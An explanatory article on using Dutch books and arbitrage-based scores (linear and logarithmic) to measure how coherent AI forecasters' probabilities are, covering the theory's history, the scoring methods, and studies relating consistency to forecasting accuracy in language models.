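# Arbitrage and Dutch-book scores for the consistency of AI forecasters

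## What is a Dutch book, and why use one to test a forecaster?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money for one side however events turn out. Philosophers and statisticians have used the idea for about a century to argue over which degrees of belief a person can reasonably hold together. More recently, AI researchers have used it to test language models. They ask a model for the probabilities of several related events, treat each answer as the price of a hypothetical bet, and calculate how much an opponent could be sure to win. These winnings measure how inconsistent the answers are, and researchers can compute them without knowing what happened.

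Here, a forecaster is any system that answers a question about an event with a probability. The number it gives is its stated probability, whether or not it reflects a belief.

### Bets that win either way

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) takes its example from the 2024 US presidential election. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning. We ignore other parties for now, so one of the two must win.

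Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A ticket on the Democrats winning costs 60 cents, and so does a ticket on the Republicans winning. The forecaster has to buy or sell at those prices, and an opponent decides which. The opponent sells the forecaster one ticket of each kind and takes in $1.20. After the election exactly one ticket pays out, so the opponent hands over $1 and keeps 20 cents.

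| Opponent's bet | Democrats win | Republicans win |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the Democratic ticket for $0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| Sell the Republican ticket for $0.60 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Total | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

Neither bet looks bad alone. The forecaster gives the Democratic ticket a 60% chance of paying $1, so by that estimate it is worth the 60 cents it costs. The loss appears only when the forecaster holds both tickets.

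A ticket's stake is the amount it pays, and its price is the stated probability multiplied by the stake, so a $10 ticket on the Democrats would cost $6. The opponent chooses whether to buy or sell the ticket, which gives the forecaster a reason to state an honest probability. In *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter on probability as degree of belief, Gillies (2000) compares the forecaster to a share dealer. A dealer who knows whether a client wants to buy or sell will quote buyers a high price and sellers a low one. A dealer who does not know has reason to quote what the share is worth.

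A Dutch book must make money in every outcome in the outcome set, which is the list of ways a group of questions could jointly resolve, so that list has to be right. The 60/60 forecaster still loses if a third party could win the election, since the opponent would keep the whole $1.20 in that case. But suppose a forecaster gives each main party 40%. If only those two parties can win, the opponent buys both tickets for 80 cents and is sure to collect $1. If a third candidate could win, both tickets might turn out worthless, and the same prices are sensible because they leave a 20% chance for someone else.

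### Coherence and de Finetti's theorem

The 60/60 forecaster's probabilities don't satisfy the three basic rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who breaks any one of these rules.

- A probability lies between 0 and 1. If a forecaster prices a $1 ticket at $1.10, the opponent sells it one, since the ticket can never pay back what it cost. If the price is below zero, the opponent "buys" the ticket and receives money for taking it.
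- Something that must be true has probability 1. If a forecaster puts 90% on "it will rain tomorrow or it will not", the opponent buys that ticket for 90 cents and collects $1.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives Brazil 15% to win a tournament, Argentina 15%, and "Brazil or Argentina" 40%. The opponent sells the combined ticket for 40 cents and buys the two single ones for 30. Whatever the combined ticket costs the opponent at the end, the single tickets bring in, and the 10 cents are safe.

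One of the two parties is certain to win the election, so "Democrats or Republicans" must have probability 1. But adding the forecaster's probabilities for the two parties gives 1.2, and no assignment of probabilities can give the same event both values.

A probability distribution assigns each outcome in the outcome set a nonnegative share of a total of 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the shares of the outcomes in which it happens. Stated probabilities are coherent if a single distribution could have produced all of them. A group of probabilities can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. For example, if a forecaster gives each of three rival candidates a 40% chance of winning, any two of those probabilities are coherent, but all three together are not because they add up to 120%.

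The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a forecaster's probabilities are safe from Dutch books exactly when they are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on testing AI systems with results from decision theory, states this theorem for a finite set of events.

One direction of the theorem is easy to show. If a distribution fits the prices, then under that distribution every ticket's average payout equals its price, so every combination of bets has an average profit of zero. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an average profit above zero, so none can exist, and a coherent forecaster is safe. The other direction is that a winning set of bets exists whenever no distribution fits. The recipes above give such a set when a forecaster openly breaks a rule. In more complicated cases, a computer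 can find one by solving a standard optimisation problem.

A Dutch book can test coherence only if incoherent forecasters are open to sure losses and coherent ones are not. If coherent forecasters were open to them too, a Dutch book would not show which kind of forecaster was being tested. Because both conditions hold, a search that finds no winning bets settles the matter for the questions asked. As Andrews points out, no further test of the same answers could show that the forecaster had broken the rules of probability, though asking more questions might.

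### Where the idea came from

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, wrote the paper "Truth and Probability" in 1926. He wanted to measure a credence, meaning an agent's degree of belief in a claim. He proposed to look at what a person is prepared to act on rather than how strongly they feel, because people have almost no feeling about the things they take most for granted. Bets were the obvious kind of action to measure. This seemed less artificial to him than it may sound, since "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Anyone who walks to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey remarked only in passing that someone with incoherent credences could have a book made against him.

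Ramsey died in 1930, aged 26, and the paper came out the following year. De Finetti had independently developed much the same theory. According to Gillies, he had a complete version by April 1928 and published it in 1930, before Ramsey's paper appeared, and he seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937. His classic statement of the theory, published that year, put the coherence of betting prices at its centre.

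Both men were writing about people's beliefs, and philosophers still dispute whether exposure to a sure loss makes a set of beliefs irrational. The tests of language models start from a more modest claim. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to anything the model believes.

### Checking a forecast before the event

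The usual way to grade a forecaster is to wait and compare its forecasts with what happened. The wait is short for a question about next week's weather, but many of the forecasts that matter most for decisions are about events years away. By the time those outcomes are known, the model will be long out of date.

Researchers therefore often test models on questions that have already resolved, and try to restrict the model to what people knew at some earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this goes wrong. Sometimes a question's inclusion in the test reveals its answer. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a birthday that would have fallen in 2026. A test run in 2025 can include that question only if it has already resolved, so the answer must be "no". Search tools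 can also leak later information. The paper reports that a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

We can check whether forecasts are consistent before we know the outcomes. Nobody can yet say whether a 30% forecast for an event in 2035 is good, but if the same forecaster gives 90% to the event not happening, the forecasts are already inconsistent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

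Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a general method on this point in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They worried that models might surpass human judges, leaving no one able to say whether a given decision was correct. A person could still check whether several decisions obeyed a simple logical rule. They tested this in chess, where machines were already far better than people. They showed the engine Leela Chess Zero positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game. The engine was consistent most of the time, but in rare cases its estimate of the winning chances moved by as much as 69 percentage points after such a change. A novice can see that at least one of the two estimates must be badly off, without knowing which.

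Forecasting was another of their cases. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, they noted, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A forecaster that said 40% for the group stage could be made to lose money whatever happened. Suppose a ticket on each event pays $1 if the event happens. An opponent sells the forecaster the ticket on Argentina winning the cup for 50 cents and buys the group-stage ticket from it for 40 cents, so the opponent is 10 cents ahead before the tournament starts. If Argentina wins the cup, the two payouts cancel. If the team goes out in the group stage, neither ticket pays. If it goes out later, the opponent collects another dollar.

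Fluri and colleagues ran four kinds of check on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using 380 questions in 1,220 variants. One kind paired a question with its negation, so the two probabilities should have added up to 100%. The total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did much worse on conditional probabilities (the chance of one event given another), with strong violations in 58.8% of cases. Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. It is still true, as Fluri and colleagues stressed, that a violation proves at least one answer is wrong, while passing a handful of checks does not prove that the answers are right.

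These checks did not yet use Dutch books. Each measured the severity of a violation in its own way, so it was unclear how to compare a failure on negation with a failure on conditional probability. The following year, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adopted guaranteed profit as the measure because, they said, it gives the checks a common unit. They also released 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve no later than 2028. Researchers could use these to score a model immediately, without waiting for the answers.

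### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A coherent forecaster can still forecast badly. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. All its answers come from a single distribution that puts all the probability on that outcome, so no set of bets guarantees a profit against it. Anyone who knows a little about the stock market would still gladly bet against it. De Finetti used to have his students quote betting prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. Gillies reports that the porter nearly always did best because he knew more about football.

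Measuring accuracy requires knowing the outcomes. The most common measure is the Brier score, which Brier (1950) devised for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double the modern ones. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.095 on today's scale. Answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

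That constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies. When a forecaster says 30%, the event should happen about 30% of the time, as it did here.

Coherent forecasts can also be poorly calibrated. Brier reported on 85 rain forecasts in which the forecasters were too confident. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Brier's scoring rule required the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, so each forecast was still coherent on its own.

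A forecaster can be accurate without being coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to the eventual winner of a two-party election and 10% to the loser. Its Brier score on the two questions is about 0.006, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster that said 50% for each. But if both forecasters traded contracts paying $1 if a party wins, at prices equal to their probabilities, an opponent could lock in a five-cent profit against the first forecaster and no certain profit against the second.

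## How is guaranteed profit turned into a score?

An opponent's guaranteed profit from an incoherent forecaster depends on how many tickets they trade. Against the 60/60 forecaster, selling one ticket on each party guarantees a profit of 20 cents, and selling a million of each guarantees $200,000. If prices are fixed and stakes are unlimited, an opponent can win any amount from even a slightly incoherent forecaster, so raw profit can't measure how incoherent a forecaster is.

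For this reason, some researchers only check whether a Dutch book exists. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on whether language models can do Bayesian inference, deliberately takes this approach. But almost every real forecaster fails such a test. Suppose a forecaster considers three outcomes equally likely and rounds each probability to 33.33%. If a ticket that pays $1 when its outcome occurs is priced at 33.33 cents, an opponent can buy all three for 99.99 cents and be sure of collecting $1. A model can also fail because its answers vary slightly between runs. Paleka and colleagues point out that nobody would reject an election model because it gave a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on another.

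To measure how inconsistent a forecaster is, a score has to limit the opponent's profit somehow. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead make prices move against the opponent as it trades, with no limit on the stake.

### The linear score

Andrews and Sarkar start from a list of events whose logical relationships they know. Their events concern a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. They divide the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges are the atoms, the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, and together they form the outcome set. Every other event, such as "between −1 and 1", is a combination of atoms.

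An incidence matrix records which atoms belong to which events. It has a 1 where the event happens in that outcome and a 0 where it doesn't. These are three of its rows, with the probabilities that a model gave in one particularly incoherent case:

| Event | Below −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | Above 1 | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
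| Return between −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

The third probability should be the sum of the other two, which is only 0.7833.

The opponent now chooses a stake bᵢ for each event i. A positive stake means buying a ticket, and a negative one means selling. If pᵢ is the stated probability and Mᵢⱼ is the matrix entry for event i and outcome j, the opponent's profit on that ticket in outcome j is bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). Its guaranteed profit is its total in whichever outcome is worst for it. The linear score is the most it can guarantee when its stakes, ignoring their signs, add up to no more than 1:

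linear score = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

In the stock example, the opponent's best plan is to buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. It pays 26.11 cents and receives 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel in all four outcomes, so the opponent keeps 1.113 cents and the score is 0.01113.

Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a problem of maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The score is the largest number t such that some permitted set of stakes earns at least t in every outcome. Andrews proposes the same program under the name "sure-loss magnitude". The score is never negative, because the opponent can always decline to bet, and by de Finetti's theorem it is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

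### Profit as a distance

The linear score is also the smallest number d for which changing each stated probability by at most d can make the forecast coherent. In the stock example, the coherent forecast of 41.11%, 39.44% and 80.56% differs from each stated probability by 1.113 percentage points, and no coherent forecast makes all three differences smaller than that.

Andrews and Sarkar prove this with a duality argument. Under the distribution that produces a coherent forecast q, event i happens with probability qᵢ, so the opponent's average profit is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). The opponent's profit in the worst outcome is at most this average, and the two are equal when the distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome. The profit that the stakes b guarantee is therefore the lowest value of Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) across all coherent forecasts q.

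We can now treat the score as the result of a game. The opponent picks b to make the sum large, and an adversary then picks a coherent q to make it small. The minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference who moves first, because the sum is linear in each player's choice and both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.)

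If the adversary goes first and chooses a coherent forecast q, the opponent does best by putting its whole stake on the event with the largest gap between qᵢ and pᵢ. It buys if qᵢ is higher and sells if pᵢ is higher, and it earns the gap. The adversary therefore chooses the q that makes the largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the score.

For a claim and its negation, the score is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. A forecaster who gives each a 60% probability scores 0.10, because the nearest coherent forecast is 50/50.

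### The logarithmic score

A market maker is a trader who always offers a price to buyers and sellers. Paleka and colleagues imagine one who runs a separate market for each question. The price in each market starts at the forecaster's stated probability, rises when the opponent buys, and falls when the opponent sells.

The prices follow a logarithmic rule that the economist Robin Hanson devised for prediction markets. An opponent that moves the price of an event from p to r earns ln r − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm and the amounts are in dollars. The logarithmic score is the largest total profit that the opponent can guarantee across the markets.

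The opponent does best against the 60/60 forecaster by moving both prices to 50%. If the Democrats win, it loses 18.2 cents on the Democratic market, since ln(0.5/0.6) is about −0.182, and gains 22.3 cents on the Republican market, since ln(0.5/0.4) is about 0.223. If the Republicans win, the loss and gain switch markets, so the opponent makes about 4.1 cents either way. The score needs no cap on stakes because the prices are now coherent and no sure profit remains.

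Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast of r earns ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, with higher scores being better. The opponent's profit is the score of its final prices minus the score of the prices it started from, so the logarithmic consistency score is also the largest guaranteed improvement in total log score that another forecast can achieve. For example, a forecast of 50% for each party would beat the 60/60 forecast by 0.041 whichever party won.

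This score is a distance to the nearest coherent forecast too, at least for questions without conditions. Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, wanted to remove sure profits from a betting market on a 64-team basketball tournament. They give a proof that the best guaranteed profit equals the "divergence" between the market's prices and the nearest coherent ones. With the logarithmic rule and a separate market for each question, the divergence is the sum over questions of

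q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Each term is the expected loss in log score from stating p when the true probability is q. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) uses the same sum to measure incoherence, and restates a theorem that the coherent forecast nearest to the original by this measure gets a better log score in every outcome.

Paleka and colleagues derive an exact formula for the simplest case. If a forecaster gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation, then

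logarithmic score = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

When b equals 1 − a, the expression in brackets is a + (1 − a), or 1, and the score is zero. The score is derived by finding the price at which the opponent earns the same whether the claim is true or false. The forecaster has in effect given the claim two probabilities, a and 1 − b. The best price lies between them, at the average of their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false). For most of the other checks, the algebra is unwieldy, so the score is computed numerically.

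To allow for noise, a check counts as failed only if the score is 0.01 or more. This threshold was chosen to match a forecaster whose probabilities for the two parties add up to 110%, such as 50% and 60%. The tolerance is narrower near the extremes. A forecaster that gives a claim 50% can give its negation 59% and still pass, but one that gives a claim 99% fails if it gives the negation 4%.

Andrews and Sarkar report the average profit without setting a pass mark. They compare it with what rounding could produce, which is at most 0.00005 because they ask for four decimal places. Averaging several sets of answers before scoring them never gives a higher result than scoring each set and averaging the scores, which matters for noisy forecasters. For example, suppose a model gives a claim 50% in both of two runs, but gives its negation 52% in the first and 48% in the second. Each run scores 0.01,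 but the averaged answers score zero.

### Which forecast is worst?

The linear and logarithmic scores can disagree about which of two forecasts is worse, even on a single claim and its negation.

| Claim, negation | Linear score | Logarithmic score | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.29 |
| 50%, 60% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 89%, 1% | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

Under the linear score, 60/60 (60% for a claim and 60% for its negation) is the worst forecast because its total misses 100% by 20 points. The forecasts 50/60 and 89/1 are equally bad because each misses by ten. Under the logarithmic score, 89/1 is the worst. A forecaster that gives a claim 89% implies an 11% chance of its negation, which is eleven times the 1% it stated. With 50/60, the implied chance of the negation is 50% and the stated chance is 60%, so the ratio between them is much smaller.

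Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive to treat these two forecasts as equally inconsistent, and for many uses they seem right. Someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster cares a lot whether its chance is 1% or 11%. But for someone placing a bet with a fixed payout, a ten-cent mispricing costs the same at any price, and the linear score measures that loss directly.

The scores also respond differently to the size of an error. Hess and Levine's approximation for a claim and its negation, which works when the total is close to 1, is

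(a + b − 1)² / [(1 − a + b)(1 + a − b)]

The numerator is the square of the error, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the logarithmic score but only doubles the linear one. The denominator shrinks when one probability is near 1 and the other is near 0, so an error of the same size raises the score more in that case.

The table's last column is a second metric from Paleka and colleagues, which does not involve bets. They imagine a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often each event occurred. Its answers would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) for an event of probability p. The metric measures how surprising an inconsistency would be if this chance variation were its only cause. For a claim and its negation, given probabilities a and b, it divides |a + b − 1| by the square root of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001, where the 0.001 prevents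 division by zero. The check fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations with 400 simulations. They chose these settings so that the failures would roughly match those of the logarithmic score, and did not estimate how noisy any actual model is. All three forecasts fail, and 89/1 again has the worst score.

### Older measures of incoherence

Statisticians and philosophers faced the same problem with people, who are rarely if ever perfectly coherent. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* is a philosophy paper about finding a measure that could explain how people can get closer to an ideal they don't reach. The candidates include normalised Dutch-book losses and distances to the nearest coherent credences. Normalising a loss means dividing it by some measure of how much was at stake, and there is more than one reasonable measure to use.

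*Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) treats each bet as an investment. If a bookie buys a $1 ticket for 60 cents, the bookie has put up 60 cents and the gambler has put up 40. The paper divides the bookie's sure loss by the bookie's contribution to get a "rate of loss", or by the gambler's contribution to get a "rate of profit". The linear score divides the sure loss by the sum of the two contributions, which is the ticket's full payout.

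Their follow-up paper, *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999), gives a case where the choice matters. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win. One bookie gives each a 50% chance, and another gives them 60%, 70% and 20%. Both sets of probabilities add up to 150%.

Against the first bookie, the gambler does best by selling a ticket on each candidate. It takes in $1.50 and pays out $1, for a sure profit of 50 cents on a contribution of $1.50, or a rate of profit of 1/3. Against the second, it does better to leave out the third candidate. Selling tickets on the first two brings in $1.30 against a payout of at most $1. The sure profit is only 30 cents, but the gambler has put up just 70 cents, so the rate is 3/7. Working out the other scores for the same prices gives:

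| Measure | 50%, 50%, 50% | 60%, 70%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of loss | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Rate of profit | 0.333 | 0.429 |
| Linear score | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.170 | 0.205 |

The two bookies tie on two measures, and the second is worse on the other two.

Another option is to cap each stake separately instead of capping the total. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) connects Dutch-book measures with distance measures, and *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) explains how the cap determines the distance. Capping the total stake gives the largest single gap to a coherent forecast, as in the linear score, while capping each stake gives the sum of the gaps, because the opponent no longer has to divide a fixed total among its bets.

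This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two forecasters each answer ten unrelated questions and their negations. Forecaster A gives 65% to both sides of one question and is coherent on the other nine. Forecaster B gives 52% to both sides of all ten.

- With a total stake of $1 across everything, the opponent can win 15 cents from A and 2 cents from B, so A is worse.
- With up to $1 on each ticket, it can win 30 cents from A but 40 cents from B, so B is worse.
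- If we compute a linear score for each question separately and average the ten, A gets 0.015 and B gets 0.020, so B is worse again.
- The logarithmic scores add up to 0.094 for A and 0.016 for B. A is worse because large errors count for disproportionately more.

Each of these rankings is defensible. A user who fears one serious contradiction has reason to prefer B, while a user who relies on many small comparisons may prefer A. De Bona and Finger found that several properties we might want in a measure of inconsistency are incompatible, so we shouldn't expect one normalisation to suit every purpose.

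*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proposes measuring losses as a fraction of the bettor's initial wealth. It considers bets placed before and after a model receives new information, with a limit on what either side can owe. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between the probability a model gives now and the average probability it expects to give after updating. The most an opponent can be sure of taking is a fraction D/(1 + D) of the initial wealth. For example, if D is 0.25, this is 20%.

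### Checking selected relations or a whole set of events

A score also depends on which logical relationships the researchers test. Paleka and colleagues use ten consistency checks, each covering a small group of questions.

| Check | What the stated probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same probability |
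| Consequence | If A implies B, A gets no more than B |
| And | "A and B" gets no more than A or B alone, and no less than 0 or A + B − 1 |
| Or | "A or B" gets at least as much as A or B alone, and no more than 1 or A + B |
| AndOr | A + B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" |
| Cond | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" |
| CondCond | A times "B given A" times "C given A and B" equals "A and B and C" |
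| ExpEvidence | A equals the average of "A given B" and "A given not B", weighted by the chances of B and not B |

The last three checks involve conditional questions. If a question's condition fails, the bet on it is called off and neither side wins or loses anything.

The checks suit ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether two countries will each pass a law on AI. Paleka and colleagues had a language model combine existing questions into these patterns and rate how relevant the questions were to each other. For each check that combines questions, they took the 200 most relevant combinations out of 2,000. They then used another model call to filter out groups whose wording didn't match the intended logic, for example because one question wasn't the negation of the other. They can add up the profits from different checks and see which kind of reasoning failed.

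A forecaster can pass many small checks and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives three rival candidates a 40% chance each, as in the earlier example, and gives 80% to each of "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C". Every pair of candidates passes the Or check. Yet an opponent can sell the forecaster a ticket on each candidate for a total of $1.20 and pay out at most $1. The guaranteed profit is at least $0.20, a linear score of about 0.067 on those three questions.

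Andrews and Sarkar's linear program accounts for every relationship within the event set at once, so it detects every contradiction of this kind. Their four ranges of returns give 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one, and the program searches all possible bets on them. The stakes that guarantee a profit also show which answers conflict. In the stock example above, the opponent needed to bet on only three of the 14 events.

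To do this, researchers must list every joint outcome correctly. That is easy for ranges of stock returns, where the logic is built into the questions. For questions about politics or technology, someone has to work out which combinations could happen, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of questions. Kato points out, in a related setting, that some mistakes in the list are more harmful than others. Leaving out a possible outcome can penalise a coherent forecaster, as in the earlier example of a third candidate. If researchers include an impossible outcome, the opponent has to guard against one more case, so the score can only stay the same or fall.

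The linear score also never falls when researchers add events to a set, because the opponent can ignore the new tickets. So a model that scores 0.01 on 14 events has not necessarily done worse than one that scores 0.005 on three. To compare two models fairly, researchers need to ask both the same questions and put the same limits on the opponent.

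## Do forecasters with better scores predict better?

Among the language models researchers have compared, those with better consistency scores have usually made more accurate forecasts. The link is weaker than the reported correlations suggest, partly because strong models tend to do well on any test. When researchers have tried to make a model more consistent, its accuracy has mostly stayed the same, and in some runs it has fallen sharply.

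### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

The closest match between consistency scores and forecast accuracy comes from Andrews and Sarkar, who asked 15 models the same questions about stock returns and scored them under the same limit on stakes. They picked 50 trading dates at random between August and December 2025, and two stocks for each date. For each of these 100 stock-days, each model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and gave probabilities for 14 events on the next trading day. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a fresh session, with no access to the other answers, because related questions usually reach a deployed model from different people in separate conversations.

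The main model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered every question five times. OpenAI had released it ten days before the sample period began. On average, an opponent could guarantee a profit of 0.21 cents per dollar of total stake. Because the linear score is also a distance, the answers were about 0.2 percentage points from coherent on average. The profit was at least 0.1 cents per dollar on 48 of the stock-days and at least one cent on six.

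The other 14 models answered each question once, and all of them were less coherent. The worst was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199, so making its answers coherent would typically have meant moving at least one of them by 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Yet ranking them by profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (identical rankings would give 1). Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed in profit by more than sampling error would explain, compared with 32 for the Brier score.

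A forecaster that gives each of the four ranges a 25% chance gets a Brier score of 0.214 on the 14 events, whatever happens. One that assumes stock returns follow a normal curve, with about 16% in each outer range and 34% in each inner one, would score about 0.205 if the assumption were right. The least accurate of the 15 models did slightly worse than the equal guesses, and the most accurate scored a little better than 0.205.

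Next-day returns are close to unpredictable, so a model can do little more than estimate how often each range comes up and apply that estimate consistently to all 14 events. This may partly explain why coherence and accuracy were so closely linked here. The link is probably weaker on questions where a forecaster's knowledge matters more.

Hindsight could also have inflated the correlation. Andrews and Sarkar note that the training data of several models ran past the end of the sample period, so it may have included the actual returns. A model that had memorized a return could give certain and correct answers about it, which would earn both a perfect Brier score and a profit of zero. There is little sign that this happened often, since no model's Brier score was far below what forecasting the usual frequencies would earn.

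### The same model, asked differently

Andrews and Sarkar then tested only GPT-OSS-120B and varied the questions. In one experiment, the model received the histories of two stocks, and some questions linked them, such as whether stock A would land in one range and stock B in another. Adding the linked questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, an increase larger than the original score.

Some of that rise could come from asking more questions, because extra events can never lower the linear score. To rule this out, they compared sets of eight questions, each with four about the ranges for stock A and four about both A and B. In a "linked" set, the four joint questions split one of A's ranges according to what B did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each joint question concerned a different range of A, so this constraint did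 not apply. On average, the linked sets gave a profit 0.00097 higher than the dispersed sets. When the questions linked two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021.

Adding an irrelevant note from the person asking reduced coherence more. Most of the seven notes tested made the answers significantly less coherent, even "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Incoherence increased most, by around ten times, with a note expressing optimism and with one in which the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. The second note could have this effect because it came with every question, including questions about an event and its opposite, and a model that leans towards 70% on both will push their total above 100%.

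Relevant information had mixed effects. Telling the model how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range made it more coherent. Instructions for turning those counts into a forecast made it much less coherent, and so did a news headline about the company. Andrews and Sarkar report profits for these variants but not Brier scores, so the headline may have improved some answers while making the set less consistent.

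Putting all 14 events in one query cut the profit almost to zero, about the level that rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event together with its opposite also made the answers more coherent, but pairing events with a looser logical connection made them less coherent. Averaging five sets of answers helped only modestly because 95% of the answers were identical in all five, so most of the incoherence was not random noise. The model could produce coherent answers, but usually did not when asked one question at a time.

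The score may not be a fixed trait of a model. Andrews and Sarkar say they have not shown that the 15 models would keep the same order if asked in a different way. They also tested only one subject, stock returns.

### Which checks go with accuracy

Paleka and colleagues had already compared consistency with accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions. They built forecasters from eight 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without prompts to reason step by step. They tested the forecasters on 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast public events, and on 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

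For each of the ten checks, they correlated the forecasters' average logarithmic score with their Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
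| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities, Cond and CondCond, tracked accuracy well on both sets. Negation, the simplest check, did not track it well, and on the news questions, forecasters whose probabilities for a claim and its negation came closer to adding up to 100% were if anything less accurate. With so few forecasters, chance could explain much of the variation between checks, though it's less likely to explain why a check did well on both sets.

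Paleka and colleagues also excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% on every question. Including very weak models would have inflated the correlation.

The paper also gives a more basic warning that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. It compares the forecasters' Brier scores with their underlying models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the ten consistency checks combined. An exam with no forecasting in it was therefore nearly as good a guide to forecasting accuracy as the combined consistency score. Cond did much better than the exam, but it was also the best of ten checks on one of the two question sets, and picking the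 best check after seeing the results makes it look better than it is.

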